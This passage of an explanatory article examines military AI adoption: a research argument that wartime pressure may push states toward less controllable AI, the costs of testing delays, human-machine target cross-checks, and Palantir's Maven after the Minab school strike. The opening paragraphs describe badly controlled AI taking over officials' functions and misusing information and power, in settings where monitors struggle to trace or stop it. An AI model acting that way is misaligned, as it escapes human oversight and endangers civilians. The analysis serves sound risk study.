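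They reason that measures that keep a system under control may make it slower, less capable or less independent, so a government short of time, money and soldiers may prefer a version with fewer of them. They call this step plausible but highly conditional. It depends on how much the safety measures reduce performance, and on whether the need for speed outweighs the usual military preference for predictable equipment. In terms of the race model, the danger is greatest when skimping on safety brings a large advantage.

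They add that a long war may wear down a weak state's institutions, leaving AI to take over intelligence, coordination or decisions that officials used to handle. A badly controlled system would then have more information and power to misuse. In a war, many AI systems and people may also be reacting to one another, which could make it hard for investigators to notice early that something is wrong, work out which system caused it, or stop it.

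All of this assumes that the countries or groups fighting such wars get highly capable AI. They might get it from an ally or download a company's published model, but Kempkey and colleagues don't predict when. They also note that the effect could reverse if AI helps human officials instead of replacing them, or improves battlefield monitoring. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran offer no clear test, because there is no public evidence that any army in them knowingly chose a less controllable language model because it was faster. The first step of the argument has more support. The staff who relied on Maven before the Minab strike were under time pressure and skipped an available check, although the tool seems to have done what its supplier promised.

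### What delay costs

Caution can also lead to deaths, as when American troops in Iraq waited two years for blast-resistant trucks. If an AI tool would protect soldiers or civilians, each month of testing similarly puts lives at risk.

As an invented example, suppose a military tool would save 10 lives a month but might have a fault that would kill 300 people. If the military tests it for three months before deploying it, 30 people die whom the tool could have saved. If testing cuts the chance of the fault from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves 12 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses, so the military should deploy the tool now. If testing cuts the chance from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, it saves 57, and the military should wait. Before testing, nobody knows whether the chance is 5 or 20 per cent, so a short first round of tests can be worth the delay even when a long one isn't.

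AI might also have prevented the Minab strike. A program could check every proposed target against public maps, school records and recent satellite images, and alert a person to any discrepancy. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies, though nobody has published how many or how serious they were. People also make grave errors without such tools. In August 2021 they misidentified a target in Kabul, and an American drone strike killed ten civilians.

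Stanley's argument for speed relies on this kind of cross-checking. He told a conference in May that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that the right combination could drastically reduce them, Breaking Defense reports. Whether it does depends on how independent the two checks are. If a person and a program each miss 10 per cent of bad targets, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. If the person accepts whatever the program says, 10 per cent still get through. Believing there are two checks may also make a commander less careful.

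Military officers have a strong motive to test tools whose mistakes would hurt their own side. A system that misidentifies aircraft can kill their own pilots, as the Patriot did, and a bad supply forecast can leave a unit without ammunition. The motive is weaker when the victims would be foreign civilians, so the loss of the civilian-harm teams matters more than one would expect from the small number of jobs involved.

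Combat also exposes faults that no test would find. Palantir built its new check within months of Minab, and Ukrainian drone makers correct some errors in weeks. But someone has to notice the fault, trace its cause and tell the people who can fix it. After Minab, the last step has been slow. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). By October, the Pentagon still had not released its investigation, which officials had for months called all but complete. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while both houses of Congress were drafting provisions to force its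 release. Unless the Pentagon shares the findings privately, Maven's users at NATO can learn only from press reports why the Americans expected the software to catch a mistake it had not been built to catch.
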